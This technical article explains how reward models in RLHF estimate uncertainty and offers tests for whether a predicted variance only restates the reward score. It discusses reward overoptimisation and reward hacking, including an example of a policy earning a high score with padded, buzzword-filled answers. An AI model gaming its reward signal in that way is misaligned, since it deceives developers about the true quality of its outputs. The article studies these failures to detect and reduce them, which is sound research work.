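# When a reward model's uncertainty estimates merely restate its reward predictions

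## Reward models and the uncertainty they report

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it in place of the humans, who are too slow and expensive to judge every response that a training run produces. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the online textbook RLHF Book divides into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. During the last step, the language model is usually called the "policy".

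Most reward models return only a score. Some also return an estimate of how uncertain that score is. A reliable estimate would be useful, because a score of 8 that could easily have been a 3 should count for less than a more certain 8. But the estimate often comes from the same network and training labels as the score, and it may only restate the score in different units.

### Learning a score from people

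The network is normally a language model with a small extra layer on top. In the standard version, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes, that layer takes the model's internal representation at the end of the response and converts it into one number. (Generative reward models, which write a critique first and score the response on the basis of it, are a newer alternative.)

Human judgements mostly come as comparisons: an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to scores. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the scores of the two responses. Then

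P(response 1 wins) = sigmoid(μ₁ − μ₂), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The difference μ₁ − μ₂ is the reward margin. If the responses score 3 and 2, the margin is 1 and response 1 should win 73% of the time; at a margin of 3, it should win 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. At a margin of 1, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked response 1 and 1.31 if the annotator picked response 2. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

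The formula uses only the margin between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. A split vote shrinks the margin, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, and the formula has no other way to represent it. If six annotators in ten prefer response 1, for example, the best-fitting margin is about 0.4. Two bland responses that people barely distinguish can end up with the same pair of scores as two responses that sharply divide people.

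The alternative is to collect ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published the first data with both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Its rating-based model learns to predict helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 by minimising squared error. The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, though comparisons pick up finer distinctions, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, the rating-based model scored 93.0 and plain Bradley-Terry 91.5, or 92.7 when stronger preferences carried more weight in the loss. The choice of format therefore makes little difference to accuracy, but it matters much more for what a predicted variance can be trained to represent.

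### Optimising against the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N: sample N responses and keep the one with the highest score. The policy itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely, and it normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

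KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the best possible policy under this objective, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(μ/β), up to a normalising constant. A two-point lead in score multiplies one response's odds relative to another by about 7.4 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.5, whether the lead comes from real quality or scoring error.

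Optimisation therefore leads the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and past some point true quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. They could not afford to have people judge every stage of the optimisation, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies while tracking both scores.

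The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-N, the curve fitted the form d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants for a given proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 when N = 1,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and their gold reward peaked at a larger d. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping and gave no better gold reward at a given distance, though according to the paper this could depend on the settings used. The design also leaves out one source of error, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas human labels often fail to match what people want.

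Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since rerun the design at a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and N up to 8,192. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Across their full range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by only 40%.

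If more data helps so little, it would be useful to know which scores to distrust. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy writes four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a short, useful response and 20 to a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords. The training method subtracts the group's mean score (9.0) from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The useful response comes out at −0.15 and the padded one at +1.66, so the next update pushes the policy towards padding. If the 20 had come with a wide margin of error, the training procedure could have given it less weight.

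### Contested answers and unfamiliar answers

A score can be uncertain for two different reasons, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgements themselves. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to send a blunt message to a relative, and the chatbot says yes. Half the annotators like the candour and half find the advice harsh. Asking a thousand more annotators would measure the split more precisely but not remove it.

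Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned from its training data. Suppose the chatbot answers a question about Estonian tax law, and the reward model's training data contain nothing similar. The reward model still has to return a number, which will be a guess, even though Estonian tax lawyers might all agree that the answer is wrong.

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is the right data, as Young (2026) shows in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The usual rule of thumb, that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, omits this condition. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one region and the question comes from another. A hidden coin flip determines the answer in the second region but has no effect in the first. No amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty,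 but a single example from the second removes it. Another million comparisons of English small talk may likewise leave the uncertainty about the tax answer unchanged. Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, describes one definition based on how much the plausible models disagree and another based on how many plausible models remain. The two definitions conflict when only a couple of models remain and they contradict each other.

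### Where the uncertainty number comes from

One source of uncertainty estimates is a variance output. In a Gaussian reward model, a second small layer learns to predict a variance σ² alongside the reward mean μ, so the reward of each response is treated as a normal distribution with its own centre and width. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) calls this variance a "direct, quantifiable signal" of the ambiguity in human data. This view is common, but whether it is correct depends on how the model is trained.

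Developers can also estimate uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble. They train several reward models that differ in their random starting point, and sometimes in their data, and measure the spread of their scores. Scores of 1, 4 and 7 have the same mean as scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, but their wider spread suggests more uncertainty. The spread is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, note that ensemble members can therefore differ by a constant on a given prompt and still agree about every comparison, in which case their spread is meaningless. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, addresses this by adding a term to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero.

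The last source is an interval. Pan and colleagues train a network to output several quantiles of the reward, take a range between two of them, and use held-out data to make it wide enough to contain the true reward a fixed share of the time, say 90%. That share is the interval's coverage, and half the interval's width serves as the uncertainty. Coverage is an average over all responses, so if a fifth of them are hard, it can reach 90% even when the intervals contain the true reward for all of the easy responses but only half of the hard ones.

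### Two ways to fit a variance

Researchers fit a variance output with one of two losses, depending on their data. In the table, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability much as the sigmoid does.

| | Gaussian negative log-likelihood (Gaussian NLL) | Pairwise Gaussian likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| What the data contain | A rating r for each response | Which of two responses won |
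| Loss | ½ log σ² + (r − μ)² / (2σ²) | −log Φ(z) if response 1 won, −log(1 − Φ(z)) if response 2 won |
| How μ and σ² enter | Separately | Only through z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) |

Ratings from several people record how much they disagree. Suppose four people rate one response 1, 2, 2 and 3, and another response 0, 0, 4 and 4. Both have a mean of 2, but the Gaussian NLL is lowest at a variance of 0.5 for the first and 4 for the second. (If σ² is held constant, the loss reduces to the squared error that Wang and colleagues used.) The variance here carries information that no score could, but (r − μ)² is large both when raters differ and when μ is wrong. A poorly fitted mean therefore inflates the variance, which then combines the two kinds of uncertainty.

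Comparison data does not include the rewards themselves. If two responses have reward means of 2 and 0 and variances of 1 each, then z, the difference in means divided by the square root of the summed variances, is 1.41, and the first response should win 92% of the time. Doubling the means and quadrupling the variances leaves z, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can never determine this joint scale. A split vote is ambiguous for a related reason, since z is close to zero both when the means are close together and when the variances are large. *RewardUQ* explains that under the plain Bradley-Terry model, all of the aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the label and none from the reward. With a Gaussian reward, disagreement can also come from variance in the reward, and a single comparison does not determine how much of it does.

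### Two jobs for one number

People want uncertainty estimates to flag both contested outputs, where a single score hides disagreement among reasonable users, and outputs whose score is wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a safety reason for flagging wrong scores: an AI judge will often be weaker and cheaper to run than the system it oversees, so it should request further guidance when its verdict is unreliable.

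Xu and colleagues built a reward model that distinguishes close calls from unfamiliar pairs, since the two need different handling. It compares two responses directly. A margin near zero indicates a close call, and a separate term measures how far the pair lies from the training data. Only pairs that score high on that term go to a stronger but slower judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Sending 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to this judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. Xu and colleagues do not send pairs to the judge just for being close calls because they think a better judge cannot do much about a real difference of opinion. That is plausible, but the comparison with random routing does not test it.

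A single σ² can't separate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement. The standard way to use it in training is to subtract it from the score, and Hahami and colleagues derive μ − σ²/(2β) as the cautious reward for a Gaussian reward model. They add that this helps only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty. If it tracks disagreement instead, the subtraction penalizes the blunt advice people disagree about and not the confidently wrong tax answer.

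σ² may also track neither disagreement between annotators nor errors in the score. Developers often remove contested examples before training. Wang and colleagues dropped 10% of their tasks because annotators' preferences were too far apart, and excluded the 22% of samples whose preferences averaged out to zero. A model trained on the remainder has few contested pairs to learn from. Both losses also constrain σ² only on responses in the training data, but optimisation produces responses unlike those, such as the padded tip with its score of 20.

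A reward model's predicted variance σ² may just follow its predicted mean μ, and researchers can test for this. Suppose σ² = 5 − μ/2 across the relevant range of scores. Subtracting σ² from μ as an uncertainty penalty then gives 1.5μ − 5, which ranks responses exactly as μ does, so best-of-N picks the same response with or without the penalty.

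## How to tell whether a variance adds anything to the reward

A learned σ restates the reward when it can be computed from μ with little or no error. The relationship can be nonlinear. A σ that peaks for middling responses and shrinks for very good and very bad ones restates μ as fully as a σ that falls steadily as μ rises. Restating μ is not always a fault in the model. On a rating scale from 0 to 4, a mean near 4 leaves raters little room to disagree, so σ ought to be small there. Either way, developers could have computed the same penalty or warning flag from μ without training a variance output.

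### A restated penalty changes the KL coefficient

The usual uncertainty penalty replaces the reward μ with μ − λσ, where λ sets its strength. *RewardUQ* lists six papers that penalise uncertain rewards in one form or another. Suppose that σ is a straight-line function of the reward, σ = a + bμ. Then

μ − λσ = μ − λ(a + bμ) = (1 − λb)μ − λa.

Every response loses the same λa, so that term doesn't affect their ranking. If λb is below 1, the multiplier on μ is positive, so the responses keep their order and best-of-N picks the same one as before. If λb equals 1, all responses tie, and if it is above 1, the penalty reverses the ranking.

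Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the margins. With the penalised reward, the usual objective becomes

(1 − λb) × (average μ) − λa − β × KL = (1 − λb) × [average μ − (β / (1 − λb)) × KL] − λa.

The factor in front and the constant at the end don't affect which policy is best, so training on the penalised reward has the same optimum as training on μ alone with a KL coefficient of β/(1 − λb). This derivation is original, but it only rearranges the standard objective. The best-policy formula that Hahami and colleagues start from gives the same result, because it depends only on the ratio of the reward to β.

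Here is the calculation for a = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 0.1, with two responses whose reward means are 1 and 2:

| | b = 0.2 | b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| σ for the two responses | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Penalised rewards | 0.3 and 1.1 | 0.7 and 1.9 |
| Margin (1 without the penalty) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Equivalent KL coefficient | 0.125 | 0.083 |

The penalty restrains the policy more strongly when σ rises with the reward. But if σ falls as the reward rises, the penalty lowers the rewards of low-scoring responses the most, which widens the margins between them and high-scoring responses. A developer who added the penalty for safety, to restrain optimisation against the reward model, would then strengthen that optimisation instead.

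The case with b = 0.2 can mislead researchers, because a restated σ can raise the gold reward without any information about which scores are wrong. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty behaves much like early stopping, and a policy that stops earlier can easily end with a higher gold reward than one that ran past the peak. A gain in reinforcement learning is therefore evidence for σ only if it remains under a retuned-KL control, in which researchers train on μ alone over a range of KL coefficients, including β/(1 − λb), and compare the gold rewards of policies that have moved equally far from the starting model.

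### When the training algorithm cancels the penalty

Some algorithms remove a restated penalty altogether. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, standardises the rewards within each group of responses to a prompt. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on visual agents, proves that multiplying every reward in a group by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the standardised rewards unchanged, even when the numbers differ from group to group. Penalising a straight-line restatement changes the rewards in this way when λb is below 1. Under GRPO, the useful tip and the padded one from the earlier example would therefore keep their standardised scores. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, β would not change either.

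*SetGRPO* (2026) checked the invariance on frozen groups of responses and found no systematic change in the training coefficients. Multiplying by a negative number, which happens when λb exceeds 1, can change them. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a multiplier shared by all responses to a prompt cancels in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, but remains if developers only subtract the group's mean. The penalty then rescales the reward again, as in the table.

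*ViRA* shows that if one response in a group of N has a lower reward than the rest, which are all equal, its standardised reward is −√(N − 1), however small the gap. In a group of 12, that is −3.3 for a gap of 1 or of 0.001. So if λb is close to 1 and the penalty nearly cancels the reward, GRPO magnifies whatever differences are left, including random error in σ.

If σ is a curved function of μ, then μ − λσ is still a function of μ. As long as it keeps rising with μ, best-of-N picks the same response. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which trains a policy to imitate best-of-N, is also unaffected, because its objective uses only the ranking of the rewards. The pick can change if μ − λσ falls over some range as μ rises. With λ = 1 and σ = μ²/4, for example, the penalised reward is μ − μ²/4, which peaks at μ = 2, so a response with a score of 2 beats one with a score of 3. This might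 help if very high scores are mostly mistakes, but it amounts to capping the reward, which can be done without a variance output.

Best-of-N is a cleaner setting for testing σ than reinforcement learning because it has no KL coefficient. Fang and colleagues used it to test the penalized reward μ + Φ⁻¹(q)σ, which is the q-th quantile of a response's predicted reward and equals μ − 1.28σ at q = 0.1. They trained their model on comparisons and two coarse labels per response, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. Selecting by lower quantiles gave responses with a higher gold reward. If σ were a linear function of μ with λb below 1, the penalty would not have changed which responses were picked, so it could not have produced this gain. A nonlinear function of μ could have, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish that σ adds information beyond μ.

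### The pessimistic reward

In most of this work λ is a setting to tune. Hahami and colleagues derive it instead, for penalties on the variance σ² rather than on σ. They imagine an adversary who chooses the reward distribution for each response and wants the average reward to be as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the chosen distribution and the one the reward model predicts. At the adversary's best choice, the average reward plus this cost is

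−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the reward model's predicted distribution of the reward r. For a Gaussian, this equals μ − σ²/(2β) exactly. The adversary's β and the β in the policy's KL penalty have different jobs and could take different values; the paper sets them equal for simplicity, which is why no free λ remains.

The Gaussian assumption can make the result too low. Suppose a response deserves a reward of either 8 or 3 with equal probability, and β = 1. The full expression gives 3.7, which is close to the lower reward. The Gaussian formula subtracts half the variance (6.25/2) from the mean (5.5) and gives 2.4, which is lower than either possible reward. Hahami and colleagues warn of the same problem in ensembles when β is small.

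Restating does more damage here than with a hand-tuned λ. Suppose σ² = a + bμ. The same algebra as before turns the pessimistic reward into

(1 − b/(2β))μ − a/(2β).

With β = 0.1, the coefficient on the variance is 5. A slope of b = 0.2 then gives every response the same penalised reward, and any steeper slope reverses the ranking. A slope of −0.2 doubles the reward, which is equivalent to cutting the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.05. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ may have compensated for badly scaled variances in earlier work. A coefficient fixed by theory can't make that correction, and a model trained only on comparisons has no fixed scale for its variances.

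### A yes-or-no label has no variance of its own

Whether σ can add information to μ depends partly on the labels. When a label records a single choice between two responses, its average determines its variance. The label is 1 if response 1 wins and 0 if it loses, so its average is p, the probability that response 1 wins. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of the squared label is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 the variance is 0.24, regardless of why p is 0.6.

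One vote from a random annotator therefore looks the same whether every annotator is undecided and picks response 1 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators always pick it and 40% never do. Statisticians are familiar with this point. In *reference on unidentifiability of observation-level variance in Bernoulli variables?*, a post to a statistics mailing list, Bolker (2011) quotes Peter Dalgaard's explanation that a variable with the values 0 and 1 must have variance p(1 − p), even if p is itself random.

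Bolker adds that the extra spread can be identified if the data come in groups. Suppose p is 0.3 for half the pairs in a dataset and 0.9 for the other half. With one vote per pair, the variance of the votes is 0.24, the same as if p were 0.6 for every pair. Ten votes per pair can reveal that p varies, because the number of votes for response 1 then has a variance of 10.5, compared with 2.4 if p were 0.6 for every pair.

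In a Bradley-Terry model, the predicted preference probability p depends only on the margin. The variance of the label is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.20 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so an uncertainty score based on p only restates the margin. *RewardUQ* explains that Gaussian noise in the rewards would flatten the sigmoid. In a single comparison, that noise is indistinguishable from a smaller margin, so a variance learned from single votes has to come from patterns across many comparisons, or else from the loss and the architecture.

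Predicting a whole distribution over p and treating its width as epistemic uncertainty does not solve this problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the losses proposed for models that do this do not favour faithful estimates of that uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) follows up by examining two kinds of loss. One kind averages over the distribution and then scores the average, so many distributions fit equally well. For example, Beta(6, 4) and Beta(60, 40) both have a mean of 0.6, although the first is about three times as wide. The other kind scores each possible p and then averages the scores, which shrinks the fitted distribution almost to a point. A regularisation term can stop the shrinking, but the width then depends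 on how much weight developers give that term.

### Predicting σ from μ

The tests below are standard statistical tools, but their arrangement into a sequence for reward models is original. The first ones take little compute and need only the model's outputs.

The quickest check is the Pearson correlation between the predicted reward μ and its uncertainty σ, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. A value near 1 or −1 means that σ restates μ. A value near 0 is much weaker evidence that σ adds anything, because σ can fall over one range of μ and rise over another, and the two trends can cancel. For example, if σ = μ² and the rewards are spread evenly around zero, the correlation is zero even though μ determines σ completely.

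Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, offers a measure that catches such U-shapes. Sort the responses by μ, replace each σ with its rank, and add up the jumps in rank from each response to the next. If σ follows a curve, neighbouring responses have similar ranks and the jumps are small. With n responses and no ties, the coefficient is

ξ = 1 − 3 × (sum of the jumps) / (n² − 1).

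As n grows, ξ approaches 1 if and only if σ is a function of μ, which is very close to the definition of restating, and 0 if and only if the two are independent. For 200 responses on a clean U-shape, ξ is about 0.97. The coefficient measures dependence in one direction only, which Chatterjee illustrates with Francis Galton's 1875 measurements of sweet peas. The size of the mother plant's peas hardly predicts the daughter's (0.11), but the daughter's size almost determines the mother's (0.92), apparently because of a quirk in how Galton's data were recorded. For reward models, the useful direction is from μ to σ. The coefficient also needs a decent sample, since with 20 responses it cannot exceed 0.86.

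To see how σ varies with μ, which a single coefficient does not show, researchers can regress log σ on μ using a spline or another flexible function. The logarithm makes a doubling of σ count equally whether σ is small or large. The regression also gives each response a residual, the part of log σ that the curve does not explain, which most of the later tests use. Researchers should fit the curve on some prompts and check it on others, since a flexible curve will also fit noise. The percentage of variation that μ explains is not enough to show whether σ adds anything to the reward. If μ explains 95% of the variation in log σ, the other 5% could still be the part that marks contested responses, while the 60% left unexplained in a weaker fit could be random error.

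Mixing prompts together can also hide restating. Suppose σ = μ on one prompt and σ = 4 − μ on another, and that μ runs from 1 to 3 on both. In the combined data, the correlation is zero and the regression finds a flat line, yet on each prompt μ determines σ exactly. Best-of-N and GRPO compare only responses to the same prompt, so they depend on the relation within each prompt. A model trained on comparisons can also end up with a different scale for each prompt, which makes this kind of pattern more likely. Researchers therefore need to repeat the regression within each prompt, but they may have too few responses to do this reliably. A cubic curve passes through any four points with different values of μ, so with four responses per prompt, a flexible regression will always find perfect restating. Fitting a straight line reduces this risk, and using dozens of responses per prompt reduces it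 further.

### Predicting the target from what is left

A σ that is partly independent of μ might still be useless. The next test is whether the independent part improves predictions of what developers want to flag, such as disagreement between annotators, over using μ and the margin alone.

A simpler test can go badly wrong, as an invented example shows. A reward model scores 20 responses, ten low and ten high. Annotators disagree about eight of the low-scoring responses and two of the high-scoring ones. The model's σ has one value for every low-scoring response and a smaller value for every high-scoring one, so it indicates only whether a response scored low or high.

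A common way to grade a warning flag is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5. The 10 contested and 10 uncontested responses here make 100 pairs. The contested response has the larger σ in 64 pairs (8 × 8), the smaller σ in 4 (2 × 2), and the same σ in 32. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which many papers would report as a success. But flagging responses for low reward would also score 0.80, and within each band every σ is the same, so the AUROC there is 0.50.

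This effect is well known in other fields. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which studies whether a language model's confidence identifies its correct answers, constructs a similar example. A model gives ten answers to each of two questions, nine of them correct on the first and one on the second. Every answer to the first question has a certainty of 1, and every answer to the second has a certainty of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an example with points on a map, in which a coordinate has an AUROC of 0.73 over the whole area but 0.47 and 0.50 in its two halves. The paper treats this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups.

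A combined AUROC can also understate how useful σ is, so a value of 0.50 does not prove that σ is useless. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018), on medical tests, shows that combined data can credit a test with accuracy that belongs to a background variable, such as age, and can also make a test look worse than it is within each group. The paper recommends reporting separate results for each level of the background variable where possible, along with an adjusted overall figure. For a reward model, the background variables are μ, the margin and the prompt. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* calculates the AUROC for each question and averages the results, leaving out questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Applied to prompts, this method would leave out any prompt where annotators disagree about every response, and those may be the prompts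 that most need a flag.

Real rewards do not fall into two separate bands, so researchers can instead fit a model that predicts disagreement from μ and the margin, add the residual σ, and check whether predictions on new data improve. The first model has to be flexible. If contested responses cluster at middling rewards and the model includes only a linear term in μ, any σ that peaks at middling rewards will improve the predictions, even though a curved function of μ could have done the same. Even a clear improvement shows only that σ helps predict disagreement. It may not help predict errors in the score, and it may predict disagreement only because it tracks something as simple as response length.

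### Shuffling σ among similar responses

Shuffling doesn't require choosing a formula for μ. An evaluator can sort responses into bands of similar reward, shuffle the values of σ within each band, and recalculate how well σ predicts the target, repeating this many times. If the real σ does no better than the shuffled ones, its predictive power comes only from the rough level of μ, which shuffling preserves. In the example with 20 responses, shuffling within a band has no effect because the values of σ in it are equal.

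*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) analyses this procedure, which shuffles σ within groups of responses that have similar μ. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the result is at least as strong as the real one. The main choice is the width of the groups. In wide groups, μ still varies, so a σ that only restates μ can pass the test because it still separates higher rewards from lower ones. Narrow groups prevent this but leave fewer responses to shuffle. Earlier theory recommended about n^(2/5) groups, or roughly 40 groups of 250 for 10,000 responses. Chen and colleagues show that much smaller groups are nearly as good at detecting a real effect. Researchers can sort the responses by μ and pair neighbours, and they lose at most a constant factor of power if the relationships change smoothly with μ.

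That smoothness condition is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Shah and Peters that, roughly, any test that controls its false alarm rate for every continuous distribution can detect real effects no better than chance. So a shuffling test of σ always assumes that responses with nearly equal μ are comparable. This assumption can fail when the responses answer very different prompts, and grouping by prompt as well as by μ helps. The theory also assumes that the data points are independent, but several responses to the same prompt are not.

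### Controls for the training run

The remaining checks involve changing or retraining a model. In a constant-σ control, researchers replace every σ with the same number and rerun the experiment. If the method uses μ − λσ as the reward, this is equivalent to using μ alone. If the method multiplies rewards by a discount, the control shrinks every reward by the same factor, which has much the same effect as raising the KL coefficient. Researchers can also hold σ constant while training the reward model to see whether an improvement in accuracy came from the learned variance or from some other part of the new loss.

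This control would be informative for the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026). The method reduces rewards when an ensemble disagrees or when simulated annotators do, and Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. Singha explicitly assumes that errors in the reward are bounded by a function that rises with both kinds of disagreement. But the nine baselines are all other algorithms, such as PPO and Conservative Q-Learning. Beating them does not show that the method discounted the right rewards, because a uniform discount might also have reduced the hacking.

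A constant σ is a weak control because a σ that merely restates μ can also beat it. A stronger control replaces each σ with the value that the regression curve predicts from μ, which removes only the part of σ that μ doesn't predict. If the policy does equally well with these values, that part contributed nothing. The control also handles curved relationships between μ and σ, which no single retuned KL coefficient can reproduce.

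Researchers can also train the reward model several times with different random seeds and check whether the leftovers agree. They should compare leftovers rather than raw σ values, because two models with similar rewards will also have similar σ values if both restate those rewards. Low agreement limits how useful the leftovers can be. If the leftovers of two runs correlate at 0.25 and the differences between runs are pure noise, then the leftover from one run cannot correlate with any target at more than 0.5, the square root of 0.25. High agreement is less informative, because the leftovers from every seed could reflect the same irrelevant feature, such as length, or the same side effect of the loss.

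Planted noise is the only check in which researchers know the right answer in advance. With ratings, they can choose responses that share some feature, such as a numbered list, and randomly raise or lower each rating by 1. The average stays the same and the variance rises by 1, so a working model should raise σ² by about 1 for those responses and leave μ unchanged. The feature must be visible in the text so that the model can learn where the noise is.

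The test is harder with comparisons. Suppose response 1 wins 90% of the time, and researchers flip 30% of the labels, so that it wins 66% of the time. A model could account for this with a larger σ, but a plain Bradley-Terry model can fit it just as well by reducing the margin from 2.2 to 0.7. Fang and colleagues ran a simulation with a known standard deviation, and the models trained only on comparisons did not recover it, while the model with the two extra quality labels did. Passing the test shows only that a model can learn a variance when there is a clear one. Failure is more informative, because real disagreement is likely to be subtler than planted noise, and a model that misses the planted noise is unlikely to detect it.

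## How Gaussian likelihood training fails on a simple curve

The Gaussian NLL is lowest when σ² matches the spread of the ratings, but a neural network trained on this loss may never get close to that minimum. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a sine wave. The target was

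y = 0.4 sin(2πx) + noise,

where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 everywhere. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian NLL, the network still fitted the wave badly after 10 million. Changing the optimiser didn't help, since no setting brought the typical error (the root mean squared error) below 0.1. The best possible value is 0.01, and a flat line through the middle of the wave would score 0.28.

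In *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,000 points spread over ten periods of the sine wave. They saw the same failure, and longer training did not fix it. Some reward models trained on human ratings also use the Gaussian likelihood loss, and their target is far more complicated than a sine wave.

### Why the poor fit persists

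For one data point with observed value y, the loss is ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). Its gradients with respect to the two outputs are

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴).

Training moves each output in the direction that lowers the loss. The first gradient moves μ towards y, as squared error would, but divides the step by σ². The second is zero when σ² equals the squared error, so training raises σ² where the mean is badly wrong and lowers it where the mean is nearly right.

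On the sine wave, the network first learns roughly the best straight line, and σ² rises to match the errors around it. This fit is fairly stable because the errors at the crests and troughs roughly balance. Random variation between batches of data eventually breaks the symmetry, and the network starts to follow the wave in one region. The errors there fall, σ² falls with them, and dividing by the smaller σ² gives that region more weight in training. The regions where the prediction is still flat keep their large σ², so they have comparatively little influence on the network and stay flat.

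In an invented example, the network already fits the wave at point A, but its prediction is still flat around point B, which is a crest. At each point, σ² has settled at the network's squared error there.

| | Point A (fitted) | Point B (not fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| σ² | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Pull on μ under squared error | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Pull on μ under the Gaussian NLL | 100 | 2.5 |

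The gradient of squared error with respect to the prediction is 40 times larger at B than at A, while the gradient of the Gaussian NLL is 40 times larger at A. Both predictions depend on the same weights, so an update that improves one can worsen the other. Suppose an update would cut the error at B from 0.4 to 0.3 but raise the error at A from 0.01 to 0.03. This would clearly reduce the total squared error. With the variances unchanged, however, the Gaussian NLL would fall by 0.22 at B and rise by 4 at A, so training works against the update.

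The minimum of the loss is still in the right place. If the network learned point B as well as it learned point A, the loss at B would drop from −0.4 to −4.1. Gradient descent doesn't get there because it follows the local slope, which is shallow at B and steep at A.

Seitzer and colleagues also describe the weighting as a change in the training data. Dividing by σ² has the same effect on the mean as training with squared error while sampling each point with probability proportional to 1/σ². In their run, the effective probability of sampling a point from the badly fitted region fell from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

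### The variance shows where the mean is wrong

Since the noise on the sine wave is the same everywhere, a correct σ would be constant. The learned σ is small where the network fits the wave and large where it does not, so all of its variation comes from the failure to learn the mean. More generally, for a given mean, the Gaussian NLL is lowest at

σ² = variance of the noise + squared error of the mean.

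The review *Position* makes the same point about this family of methods. Better training can shrink the second term, but any remaining error in the mean still counts as noise.

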